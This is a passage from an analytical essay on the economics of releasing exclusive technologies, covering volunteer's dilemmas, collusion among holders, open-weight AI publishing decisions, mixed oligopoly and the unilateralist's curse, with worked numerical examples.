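Other results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), players who moved one after another left the work to others most with best-shot goods and least with weakest-link goods. Kopányi-Peuker also describes an experiment in which Linda Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but two-thirds of those did so only at the last moment, and holders of a technology usually have no such deadline.

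The stakes in all these experiments were small. Weak altruists who stand to lose a large part of their fortune are probably most like Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three at the higher cost, and more than half of those failed.

### When holders differ

The formula assumes that all holders are alike and know it, but a holder rarely knows how much release would cost the others or how much they care. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020) study this case in *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, building on earlier work by Jeroen Weesie. Each player knows only their own ratio of cost to benefit, and volunteers if that ratio is below a threshold. The threshold falls as the group grows, because each player relies more on the others.

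A larger group can still do better. Suppose the holders' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the group fails if every ratio is above the threshold. With two holders, the threshold is 0.5 and the chance of failure is 25%. With ten, the threshold falls to about 0.18, but the chance of failure is only 14%. With fifty, the chance of failure is about 5%. The better chance of finding somebody who cares a great deal outweighs the fall in the threshold.

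Holders can also wait to see whether someone else acts. In Bliss and Nalebuff's *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (1984), players choose how long to wait before acting. Those with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost acts first. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg, who analyse a related game, point out that this avoids wasteful duplication, because the delay sorts out who should act.

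The length of the delay can be worked out. Say that a holder's cost is a fraction *x* of the benefit, and that postponing the benefit by a year costs 10% of its value. At the moment she acts, waiting slightly longer must cost her as much as it gains her. It costs her 10% a year of the 1 − *x* she would get by acting, and it gains her *x* if another holder steps in first. If the costs are spread evenly between zero and the whole benefit, she waits

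10 × (*N* − 1) × [1/(1 − *x*) + ln(1 − *x*) − 1] years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

A holder whose cost is half the benefit waits about 3 years if there is one other holder, and 28 years if there are nine others. But the group waits only until its most willing member acts. The average delay is ten years divided by the number of holders, or five years for two holders, one year for ten and about ten weeks for fifty.

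Adding holders speeds up release only if one of them might be a strong altruist, whose cost is close to zero. If all of them are known to be weak altruists, with costs between 40% and 60% of the benefit, the average delay rises from about 4.5 years with two holders to 6.5 years with ten.

### Paying together

Some holders care too little to act alone even if they are certain that nobody else will. They may still be willing to act together.

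Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) develops an idea that goes back to the economist Milton Friedman. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose 100 holders each value a unit of contribution, whoever makes it, at 0.02. A holder who pays 1 unit alone gets only 0.02 in value, so she keeps her money. If all 100 pay 1 unit each, the total is worth 2 to each holder, twice what she paid, even though none of them has become more generous.

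An agreement like this is worthwhile if the number of people multiplied by the value each puts on a unit of the shared project, relative to a unit of their private ones, is more than 1. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy and value their private projects a thousand times as much as a project they all share. If they all switch to the shared project, each is a thousand times better off by their own standards. Forethought suggests that what people's shared goals are may therefore matter more than how much they care about them, since people could also agree to pursue something worthless or cruel.

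Each holder would rather let the others contribute. If 99 holders contribute and one doesn't, she keeps her 1 unit and enjoys a good she values at 1.98, for a total of 2.98 instead of the 2 she would get by contributing. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, which Forethought still considers the best method. That could work if the holders are firms and rich people within one country, but if they are states, no government can tax them all.

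The holders could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone joins. Nobody can then gain by staying out, but a single refusal prevents the contract from taking effect. If each of 100 holders is 99% likely to sign, all of them will sign only 37% of the time. With ten holders, all would sign 90% of the time, but each would have to value a unit at more than 0.1.

Requiring only 90 signatures out of 100 makes the contract less fragile but gives people a reason to stay out. A holder's signature is decisive only if exactly 89 others sign, and signing then leaves her 0.8 better off. If 90 or more others sign, joining leaves her 0.98 worse off. If each of the others is 90% likely to sign, she has a 13% chance of being decisive and a 46% chance of being unnecessary, so she stays out, and everyone else can make the same calculation. Forethought finds that contracts of this kind usually fail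 among thousands or millions of people unless the gains are enormous. It also worries that people with advanced technology might change their values to avoid being asked to contribute.

Paying together works better for some costs than for others. Suppose ten holders each have a weight of 0.02, so each values a gain of 1,000 to others at 20. If the technology needs a factory that costs 50, none of them will build it alone, but they could each pay 5 for something they value at 20. Now suppose release requires no spending but would reduce each holder's income by 40. Each would lose 40 for something she values at 20, and sharing the losses wouldn't help because every holder already bears her own. Holders can therefore cooperate to pay for pills, plantations or nanofactories much more easily than they can agree to give up an exclusive technology.

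An agreement to match donations also won't increase giving by people who give a fixed share of their income regardless of what the money achieves. Somebody who always gives 2% to charity won't give more even if 99 others agree to match her. Forethought thinks people today often behave like this.

If holders can't reach an agreement, one rich holder may give more than many who split the same wealth. Suppose each person values the first 10 units she keeps at 1 each, has no selfish use for more, and values each unit given to others at 0.05. One person who owns 100 units keeps 10 and gives away 90, while ten people who own 10 units each give nothing. An agreement wouldn't help the ten, because a unit given away is worth only 0.5 to them together, less than the 1 it is worth to its owner. If each of them valued it at 0.2, it would be worth 2 to them together, and under an agreement they would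 give away all 100.

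## Agreements among holders to keep the technology exclusive

An altruist who can supply a technology on her own may still face other holders who want to keep it exclusive. How much difference she makes depends on what those holders would do without her. If they can't stop competing with each other, buyers may get the technology cheaply even if nobody is altruistic.

### How selfish rivals lower the price

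Two firms can make the same drug for £1 a packet. If one charges £10, the other can charge £9.90 and take every customer. The first then cuts its price to £9.80, and so on until the price is close to £1. Anyone with £1 can then buy the drug, even though neither firm has released the recipe or cares about patients. Hughes hoped that competition would lower the price of goods from assemblers in this way. Competition can also lower the price of a licence.

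Both firms would earn more by staying at £10. They may manage this without discussing it if each expects the other to answer a price cut with a price war. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), shows that whether such an understanding can last depends on the firms' *discount factor*, δ. This is how much they value a pound of profit in the next period compared with a pound now. A firm with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values £100 next year at £90 today.

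Let *n* firms share a total profit of π in each period while the price stays high. A firm that keeps to the high price earns π/*n* every period, which is worth (π/*n*)/(1 − δ) altogether. A firm that slightly undercuts the others earns almost all of π once and nothing afterwards, because the others respond by cutting the price to cost. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting if

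(π/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The discount factor therefore has to be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five, 0.9 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. With more firms, each gets a smaller share by cooperating and can take more customers by undercutting. If firms discount the future only because money earns interest, two firms can keep the price high at interest rates up to 100% a period, but fifty can do so only at rates up to about 2%.

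A period here is the time the other firms need to respond to a price cut. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, two firms can sustain a high price even if a response takes six years, while ten firms must respond within one year. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the American government broke up collusion among vaccine makers by buying in bulk. Each contract was bigger and the next one further away, which made undercutting more tempting.

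Growth makes collusion easier, because firms have more future profit to lose. If profits grow by 50% a year, the threshold for ten firms falls from 0.9 to 0.6. But the threshold rises if newcomers are likely. For two firms, it goes from 0.5 to 0.67 if there is a 50% chance each year that a newcomer will arrive and drive the price down to cost for that year. A booming technology tends to attract newcomers, so growth mostly helps firms collude when they can keep others out, with patents or by other means.

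Altruism matters most when there are few holders, they can respond to each other quickly, and newcomers can't easily join them. A small group is less likely than a large one to include an altruist, but competition within a large group might have made the technology cheap anyway.

### Why selfish firms sometimes release a technology

Some companies go further than cutting prices and publish the *weights* of their AI models, which are the numbers set during training. Other people can then run and modify their own copies.

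Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, explains how a company can profit from publishing its model. A company that keeps its model closed can charge outsiders to use it. If it publishes the model, it loses those fees, but outsiders improve the model for free and the company can use the improvements in its other products. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, talked of building generative AI into all of Meta's products and did not expect its Llama models to earn much money soon.

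In Habibi's model, whether the company publishes depends on how far it is ahead of the best model that people can already download. If its lead is small, outsiders won't pay much, so publishing costs the company little. Beyond a certain lead, the company would gain more from charging fees than from the help it would get by publishing.

Data on 86 models fit this prediction. When a model scored 10 points above the best open model on a 100-point test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Companies were less likely to publish than other organisations, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies. These are correlations in data from before 2025, and better models were more likely to have scores available.

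Habibi expects medium-sized owners to be the most open, where size means the share of possible AI products that a company owns. A small company has few products to improve and needs the fees. A company that owns most of the products does most of the improving itself, so outside help adds little. A developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) made a similar point about start-ups, which mainly sell access to a model. Big companies have other services to sell, but for small ones "the model itself is all they have."

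Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, also find that developers tend to prefer keeping a model fully closed as its performance improves, because a good enough model earns subscriptions without anyone else's improvements. A reputation for openness or legal penalties for staying closed can push a developer toward openness.

Developers also have to think about keeping customers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, describe a customer who learns to get good results from one company's model and would have to learn again with another. The company can help this customer by publishing tools and documentation, but these also make switching to a rival easier.

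If the customer's experience matters little, the company does best to publish everything and charge a high fee before the customer leaves. If experience matters more, the company publishes less to keep the customer. If experience matters a great deal, the company can safely publish more again and lowers its fee so that the customer gains experience sooner.

A company that shares its technology because doing so is profitable may stop when its circumstances change. Meta made Llama's weights widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without publishing the weights. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but it kept its best models closed.

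On this evidence, selfish companies are most likely to release a technology when it is only slightly better than what everyone already has. An altruist can make the most difference when she has a large lead, which is also when releasing the technology costs her the most income.

### One altruist among five holders

Suppose five holders keep a technology exclusive and each earns 20 per period. With a discount factor of 0.95, each holder's earnings are worth 20/(1 − 0.95) = 400. A selfish holder who undercut the others would get 100 once and then nothing, so the agreement lasts as long as all five are selfish.

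Now suppose one of the five is an altruist. If she released the technology, she would lose the 400 and others would gain 100,000, after subtracting what the other four holders lose. By the release rule, she releases it if her weight exceeds 400/100,000, or 0.004.

The usual punishment for breaking such an agreement is a price war, which doesn't deter an altruistic holder. It would take away earnings she has already decided to give up and make the technology cheaper, which is what she wants. To deter her, the other holders have to threaten something she would otherwise keep, such as her savings, her other businesses or her freedom.

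If they can create a 70% chance of a penalty that costs her 8,000, the expected penalty is 5,600. This raises her total cost to 6,000 and the weight she needs to 0.06.

The other holders can also try to make the release fail. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the expected gain to others falls to 10,000 and the weight she needs rises to 0.6. This assumes she loses her earnings and bears the penalty even if the release fails.

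| What the other holders do | Her expected cost | Expected gain to others | Weight she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 100,000 | 0.004 |
| Threaten a penalty | 6,000 | 100,000 | 0.06 |
| Threaten a penalty and block nine attempts in ten | 6,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 |

Prevention is a powerful deterrent. To raise the weight from 0.06 to 0.6 by punishment alone, the others would have to increase the expected penalty from 5,600 to 59,600. If they could instead cut a holder's chance of success below 6%, even an impartial holder wouldn't try to share the technology.

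They could also bribe her. The other four would lose 400 each from the release, so together they would pay up to 1,600 for her silence, probably in instalments so that she couldn't take the money and publish anyway. If there were no penalty, the bribe would raise her cost of releasing the technology to 2,000 and the weight she needs to 0.02. A holder with a weight of 0.03 values the release at 3,000 and would refuse the bribe.

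The agreement is worth only 2,000 to all five holders, while breaking it is worth 100,000 to everyone else. Outsiders could therefore afford to pay the holders for the technology. But if the outsiders are millions of individuals, each would prefer that others pay.

### How holders can stop a release

Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a threat of punishment works only if the punishment is severe enough and the other firms will want to carry it out when one of them cheats. Firms that agree on prices can often meet both conditions because they can repair the agreement afterwards. They cut prices for a while to punish the cheat, then raise them again. In one European court case, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with a particular rival.

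If an altruist irreversibly releases the technology, the other holders can punish her but can't make the recipe secret again, so the threat of punishment helps them only if it deters her beforehand. If punishing her would be a burden, they may not do it, and she may ignore the threat because she expects this. They are more likely to follow through if they have other secrets to protect, or if a court will punish her for them.

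After a failed release, by contrast, the holders still have a secret to protect. If an attempt has a 90% chance of success and the others would punish only failure, the expected penalty is 560 instead of 5,600, and the weight the altruist needs falls from about 0.067 to 0.011. The threat of punishment therefore deters an altruist less if she expects to succeed.

Holders who want to prevent the release have several methods, starting with monitoring. Monitoring is difficult in price agreements because a firm that suddenly loses its sales may not know whether demand has collapsed or a rival has secretly cut its price. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, the firms have to start a price war in either case, since cheats could otherwise blame a collapse in demand. No agreement can last in this model if demand collapses more than half the time.

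Everyone can see that a release has happened, but they may not know who did it. If the recipe appears anonymously and any of five holders could have published it, punishing all five would hurt four innocent ones. Monitoring who opens the files and blocking copying before a release are more useful than punishing all five afterward.

Holders can also divide the knowledge, like the three engineers who each knew a third of a recipe. Five firms might each make one component and send the others only finished parts. But any one firm could then stop production for all five, so holders who distrust each other may prefer to risk a leak.

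Holders can also choose members who are unlikely to release the technology. If 5% of candidates are altruists and vetting rejects four-fifths of them, the chance that a group of ten holders includes at least one altruist falls from about 40% to about 10%. Vetting can't exclude somebody who discovers the technology independently.

The law can help or hinder holders who want to keep a technology exclusive. Antitrust law usually bans explicit collusion, so firms can't ask a court to enforce a promise to keep prices high. They may still be able to sue over a stolen trade secret or an infringed patent. States can write the rules themselves, as they have with nuclear export controls, and can imprison people who break them. They can also use sabotage or war against other states.

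### Commitments that others can check

So far, each holder has had to guess what the others will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers institutions that can read each other's rules before acting, as one company can read another's bylaws or one program another's code.

Two selfish players in Bob and Sally's position can both do better if they let programs decide for them and each program can read the other's code. The simplest such program contributes only if the other program is an exact copy of itself, so even a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation.

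A more flexible program follows the rule "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. If its method of checking proofs is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects, so no opponent can exploit it. Another program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If its limit is only ten characters, it will cooperate even with a program that always defects, because the proof is longer than that. A limit of a billion characters is enough to find the proof. A careless inspection of a real company could miss a cheat in the same way.

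Selfish holders could use similar commitments to keep a technology exclusive. Five of them with a discount factor of 0.5 are too impatient to keep the price high through threats alone, but they might manage it with rules that each can check. They could admit a new member only if it ran the technology on machines that prevented copying. They could also make punishment automatic, so that the threat stayed believable even if nobody had a reason to carry it out after a release. An altruist who accepted these rules to become a holder might then be unable to release the technology.

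Altruists could use checkable commitments too, for example to make their agreements to pay together easier to trust. Before anybody threatened her, an altruist could also bind herself to publish on a certain date. A later threat couldn't change her decision, although the others could still try to stop her by force.

These methods work much better for software than for people. Critch and colleagues assume that each institution can see how the other really operates, but nobody can inspect an engineer's memory or intentions. Even with full visibility, some designs that seem likely to cooperate end up defecting against each other, and others cooperate when they seem likely to defect.

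### Protecting profits and protecting the public

If five laboratories agreed to keep the recipe for a deadly germ secret, an impartial altruist would help to enforce the agreement. An agreement to keep the recipe for a cheap drug secret could use the same contracts, locks and penalties, but it would harm the public.

Outsiders can judge the holders' motives partly by whether they share what is safe to share. For example, keeping a germ's recipe secret to protect people doesn't require laboratories to charge a high price for the vaccine. If they could lower the price without revealing anything dangerous and choose not to, they probably care about profit as well as safety.

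In AI, the two motives can lead to the same demands. Habibi finds that a company with a large lead would gain if outsiders became worse at improving open models, because it could then charge more for its own. A company with a small lead would gain by supporting them. He considers this relevant to recent calls by large technology companies for rules on publishing advanced models. But a more capable model may be more dangerous to publish, so a company sincerely worried about safety might ask for the same rules.

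Agreements that protect the public can be harder to sustain than agreements to keep prices high. Price agreements earn firms a shared profit for as long as they last, but firms that agree not to sell a dangerous service earn nothing from it, and the first to break the agreement gets all the customers. Selfish firms will keep such an agreement only if they would suffer enough from the service's harm or from a penalty. One altruist among them can refuse to sell, but her refusal doesn't stop the others.

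### When firms agree to share

Selfish holders can also agree to share and then break the agreement. Suppose two firms exchange their research results every year. Each firm gains 30 from the result it receives and loses 10 in advantage by sharing its own, for a net gain of 20 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the exchanges from next year onwards are worth 180 to each firm. A firm with an ordinary result shares it, because keeping it would avoid a loss of only 10 and could end the exchanges.

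Then one firm makes a breakthrough that would be worth 250 if it stayed secret. The firm expects only 180 from future exchanges, so it keeps the breakthrough to itself. The agreement could therefore work for years and fail at the first important discovery. This fits Habibi's finding that companies with a bigger lead are less open. He also notes that nineteenth-century ironmakers in Cleveland, England, freely exchanged improvements in furnace design, and that such exchanges often involved small firms with little money for research.

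It can also be hard to agree on each member's share. Another developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* said that it is almost impossible to agree on how to divide the profits from a model, because nobody can easily measure how much each partner's data, computing power and algorithms contributed to it. A third said that big companies hardly collaborate at all, even when they publish their models.

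An altruist would keep sharing longer, but her partner might take advantage of this. With a weight above 10/30, or about 0.33, she would send her results even if she got nothing back. A selfish partner who knew this would have no reason to send anything in return. The altruist could do better by making her help conditional on her partner's, if she could convince her partner that she would otherwise stop.

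### An altruist who stays in the market

An altruist who can't release the technology, or doesn't think she should, can still use it to sell goods cheaply. Economists call a similar situation a *mixed oligopoly*, a market with a few competing firms where at least one, usually owned by the state, has a goal other than profit. Poyago-Theotoky (2024) surveys the theory in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*. In the standard version, the public firm maximises *welfare*, the total gain to buyers and all the firms.

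If every firm has the same constant cost per unit, one altruistic firm is enough to bring the price down to cost. It supplies the whole market, and its rivals produce nothing because they can't make a profit.

An altruist can lower the price even if she is less efficient than her rival. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. The altruist's cost is 20 a unit, and her only rival's is zero. If both sought profit, the price would be 40. If she maximises welfare instead, she makes 60 units and her rival makes 20, which brings the price down to 20. Her rival earns a profit and she breaks even.

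She needs enough capacity to do this. De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, study a public firm among *n* private ones and reach a less encouraging result. In their worked-out case, each additional unit costs a firm more than the last. A firm that makes *q* units pays *kq*²/2 plus a fixed cost, where *k* measures how quickly costs rise. The price is *a* minus total output. If all the firms choose their output at the same time, the public firm makes

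*a*(1 + *k*)/[(1 + *k*)² + *nk*]

units, and each private firm makes

*ak*/[(1 + *k*)² + *nk*].

The table shows what happens if *a* is 100 and *k* is 1. It leaves out fixed costs, which are the same whether or not the public firm seeks profit.

| Private rivals | Price if she maximises welfare | Price if she seeks profit | Welfare if she maximises it | Welfare if she seeks profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
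| 1 | 40 | 50 | 3,200 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 33 | 40 | 3,611 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 29 | 33 | 3,878 | 3,889 |
| 9 | 15 | 17 | 4,497 | 4,514 |

With three or more rivals, welfare is higher if the altruistic holder seeks profit. De Fraja and Delbono called this result "rather paradoxical" in their earlier working paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (1986). When she tries to maximize welfare instead, she produces too large a share of the goods. With three rivals, her last unit costs 29 to make, while each rival's last unit costs 14. If she makes less, they make more, at lower cost.

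The losses in the table are small, though, and buyers still pay less when she maximises welfare. Total welfare is lower only because a pound of profit for her rivals counts the same as a pound saved by a buyer. An altruist who cares more about poor patients than about rich shareholders should therefore be slower to start seeking profit.

She can also avoid the problem by choosing her output before her rivals choose theirs. With three rivals, she would make about 22 units instead of 29, and welfare would rise to 3,906, higher than either figure in the table. A firm that moves first can always choose the same output as a profit-seeking firm, so trying to maximise welfare can't reduce it.

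Being less altruistic would have the same effect. Poyago-Theotoky describes work by Toshihiro Matsumura on a firm that puts weight θ on welfare and 1 − θ on its own profit. Welfare already includes that profit, so θ is the same as the altruistic weight, *w*. In the example with three rivals, an owner with a weight of about 0.57 would choose to make 22 units without having to move first. She would do more good than an impartial owner, who would make more and so lead her rivals to make less. Matsumura and Kanda later found that full welfare maximisation is best when domestic firms can freely enter the market.

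In all these cases, the same few firms keep the technology. De Fraja and Delbono also consider a government that controls the whole industry. With four firms, it would achieve a welfare of 4,000, the most those firms could provide. Ten profit-seeking firms would achieve 4,514. So if the altruist could release the recipe and six new producers entered the market, she would do more good than she could by choosing any price or output, provided each new producer's fixed cost was below about 85.

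## Releases by altruists who misjudge the consequences

A group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates a strain of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences but could also help somebody build a biological weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the strain at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

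This invented case comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Everyone in it, including the scientist who talks, wants what is best for the world. But each of them can publish alone, so the most optimistic person decides for the group. The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency of well-meaning people in this position to act too often.

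The curse also applies when there is no secret to reveal. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, which had almost none, and only one of them had to do it. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the risk grows with the number of altruists

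In the paper's model, release has a true value *V* for the world, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* altruists makes her own estimate of *V*. Her estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and her error is independent of the others' errors. Any altruist whose estimate is above zero releases the technology and loses nothing by doing so.

If *V* is −1, a holder wrongly releases the technology when her error is more than +1. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is below *x*. She holds back with probability *F*(1), or in general *F*(−*V*), and all *N* altruists hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them releases the technology is therefore

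1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

The table assumes the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and +1.

| True value of release | 1 altruist | 4 altruists | 10 altruists | 50 altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 21% | 68% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| +1 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If four altruists hold a harmful technology, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them will release it, although each would probably hold it back. Having more holders helps when the technology is good, because release is again more likely. A sole altruist fails to release a technology worth +1 about 16% of the time, while all four almost never hold it back.

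A very harmful technology is less likely to be released if altruists' errors in judging its value stay the same size, because nearly everyone can then see that releasing it is a bad idea. But if release is worth −3 and the errors are three times as large, the chance that at least one of ten altruists releases it is again 82%. People's estimates of a rare disaster may well differ that much, since they have so little data.

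*N* counts only the altruists, who may be a small minority of the holders. Suppose each of fifty holders has a 5% chance of being altruistic enough to release a technology she thinks is good. There is then an 88% chance that at least one of them releases a beneficial technology worth +1, and a 33% chance that at least one releases a harmful technology worth −1.

The most optimistic altruist may also determine when the technology is released. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for people who want to protect AI systems that might have morally important mental states, warns that whoever acts first has probably acted too early. If ten altruists each guess the best release date with a typical error of two years, the earliest guess will be about three years early on average.

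### What the others' silence reveals

Bidders at auctions have a similar problem, called the *winner's curse*. If several companies estimate how much oil lies under a field, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. A careful company bids only what the oil would be worth if its own estimate turned out to be the highest.

An altruist can likewise ask how good or bad it would be to release the technology if everyone else had decided against it. She can ignore the other cases, because her choice changes nothing if somebody else releases it.

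*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, applies this reasoning to a simple case. Release is equally likely to be good or bad, and three holders each judge correctly 75% of the time and act on their own judgment. A holder who thinks release is good should be 75% confident on that evidence alone. But her choice matters only if the other two think release is bad. In that case, the chance that it is good is only 25%, so she should hold back.

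Release can still be the right choice. If all the holders stayed silent regardless of their judgments, their silence would be no evidence of what they thought, so a holder who was 75% confident should go ahead.

The post's solution is for holders to leave the decision partly to chance. With fifteen holders, each one who thinks release is good should go ahead with a probability of about 14.5%. About eleven of the fifteen will recognise a good technology, while only about four will mistake a bad one for good. If each of these people has only a small chance of acting, somebody is much more likely to release a good technology than a bad one.

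*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that if identical altruists who can't communicate all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can do better by departing from it alone. If that strategy has each altruist act on a favourable judgment only with some probability, one of them can ignore the probability without making the outcome worse on average. That is a poor reason to ignore it, since the others can reason the same way. If all the holders in a group of fifteen acted on every favourable judgment, the chance that they would release a bad technology would rise from 43% to 99%.

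Bostrom and colleagues have each holder set a higher bar instead. They assume that the values of possible releases follow a bell curve around zero, with the same spread as the errors in the holders' estimates. A sole holder should then release the technology if her estimate is above zero. With two holders, each should release it only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four holders use a bar of 1, the chance that at least one of them releases a technology worth −1 is 9%, compared with 50% if they use a bar of zero. The chance that at least one releases a technology worth +1 is still 94%.

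People often fail to reason this way. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) builds a theory on evidence that people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares such theories with an experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994). In one version of the experiment, buyers who ignored what the seller knew would bid too much. The average bid was 3.78, while fully rational buyers would have bid about 3. In another version, such buyers would bid too little, and the average was 0.74 instead of about 1.

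Experienced firms may do better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. But those firms could learn from one auction to the next, while somebody with a powerful technology may face this choice only once.

### Talking, voting and giving way

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group's bias towards acting can be expected to disappear. Besides adjusting their beliefs, holders can discuss the evidence or let a vote or an institution decide. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought," meaning that someone who defers to a vote can still think the majority is wrong.

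Discussion works very well if people report their estimates honestly and their errors are independent. Ten holders who acted on their average estimate would release a technology worth −1 less than 0.1% of the time, instead of 82%. But holders may not know who the others are, and people often disagree even after hearing the same facts. Discussing a dangerous discovery can also reveal it to people who don't yet know about it.

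The next table applies several rules to the fifteen holders who are each right 75% of the time.

| How they decide | Chance they release a bad technology | Chance they withhold a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own judgment | 99% | almost zero |
| Each acts on a favourable judgment 14.5% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One holder decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |
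| Everyone must agree | almost zero | 99% |

Letting one person decide works better than having fifteen careful people guess what the others think. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide. Nobody would accept this rule in practice, but it shows that even an arbitrary way of choosing who decides can remove the unilateralist's curse. A majority vote does much better because it uses everybody's information.

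If the holders can't vote, each can imagine a vote and act only if she thinks most of the others would agree. This helps less than a real vote, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their views.

It is also hard to say who should vote. If only the holders do, they may overrule millions of people whom the release would affect. Limiting the vote to holders also excludes anyone who could have developed the technology but thought it too dangerous to try, which tilts the vote towards release. But outsiders may be unable to judge the HIV strain without learning how to make it. Perhaps a holder who intends to release the technology whatever the result shouldn't vote, since only the others are giving up some of their freedom to act.

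Existing institutions can sometimes decide about a release in place of individual holders. A group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. A conference the following February produced guidelines. National laws are less reliable because countries may decide differently, and a technology can spread from a single permissive country.

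A less demanding remedy is to require a few holders to agree before release. If ten altruists each have a 16% chance of wrongly favouring release, as they do when the technology is worth −1, the chance that at least one favours it is 82%, compared with 49% for at least two and 20% for at least three. A technology worth +1 would almost always have three supporters, so requiring three holders to agree would prevent most bad releases and hardly any good ones.

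Holders can also ask critics to look for mistakes in their reasoning, which is especially important because inventors tend to overrate their own ideas. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a difficult question correctly 90% of the time, leaving a 65% chance that at least one gets it wrong. If internal and external critics cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance falls to 26%.

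### When any holder can block a good release

The unilateralist's curse is reversed when a release needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to free the god Baldr from the underworld if everything weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he has to stay.

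Suppose ten engineers each know a different part of a recipe, and releasing it would be worth +1. If each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release harmful, there is an 82% chance that at least one refuses to publish. This can happen even if all ten are impartial altruists.

The advice for holders also reverses. An engineer's refusal matters only if everyone else has agreed, and their agreement is evidence that release is good. Under the assumptions behind the earlier thresholds, each of four engineers should refuse only if her estimate is below −1. An engineer with an estimate of −0.5 should agree to release if she holds a quarter of the recipe, but keep it secret if she holds all of it.

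The same problem can affect a treaty that every signatory must ratify. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can also veto most resolutions. Some vetoes may reflect an honest but mistaken judgment about what is good for the world, though others plainly serve the vetoing country's own interests.

### Silence from holders who don't care

The argument about silence works only if the other holders would have acted had they thought release was good, but a selfish holder stays silent either way.

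Suppose an altruist is 75% confident that releasing the technology is good, and nine other holders have not released it. If all nine are altruists who each act on their own judgment and are right 75% of the time, their inaction lowers the chance that release is good to less than 1 in 6,000. But if each has only a 5% chance of being an altruist, their inaction lowers it only to about 70%. An altruist in an exclusion agreement should therefore learn very little from the fact that nobody else has broken it.

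She should be just as wary of a vote among these holders, most of whom would lose money if the technology became widely available. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by leaving. If the bosses believe that they are serving the common good, the principle of conformity could help to keep the cartel together, even though the public would be better off if each boss left as soon as he wanted to.

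### Shared mistakes

Holders who read the same research and work with the same people are likely to make similar mistakes. If half of the variation in ten altruists' errors comes from a flawed report they have all read, the chance that at least one of them releases a technology worth −1 is about 54%, compared with 82% if their errors were independent. If they all made the same error, the chance would be 16%, the same as for a single altruist.

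Shared errors also make the remedies less useful. If the ten altruists act on their average estimate, the report raises the chance of the harmful release from less than 0.1% to about 9%, because averaging removes their separate mistakes but not the one they share. Consulting somebody who hasn't read the report therefore helps, even if that person knows less than the other holders.

### Institutions and mavericks

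In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks that society often has the problem under control. A researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because years of testing will follow and somebody else can stop the drug later. Entrepreneurs can likewise try ideas that most people consider worthless, and society gains from the few that succeed.

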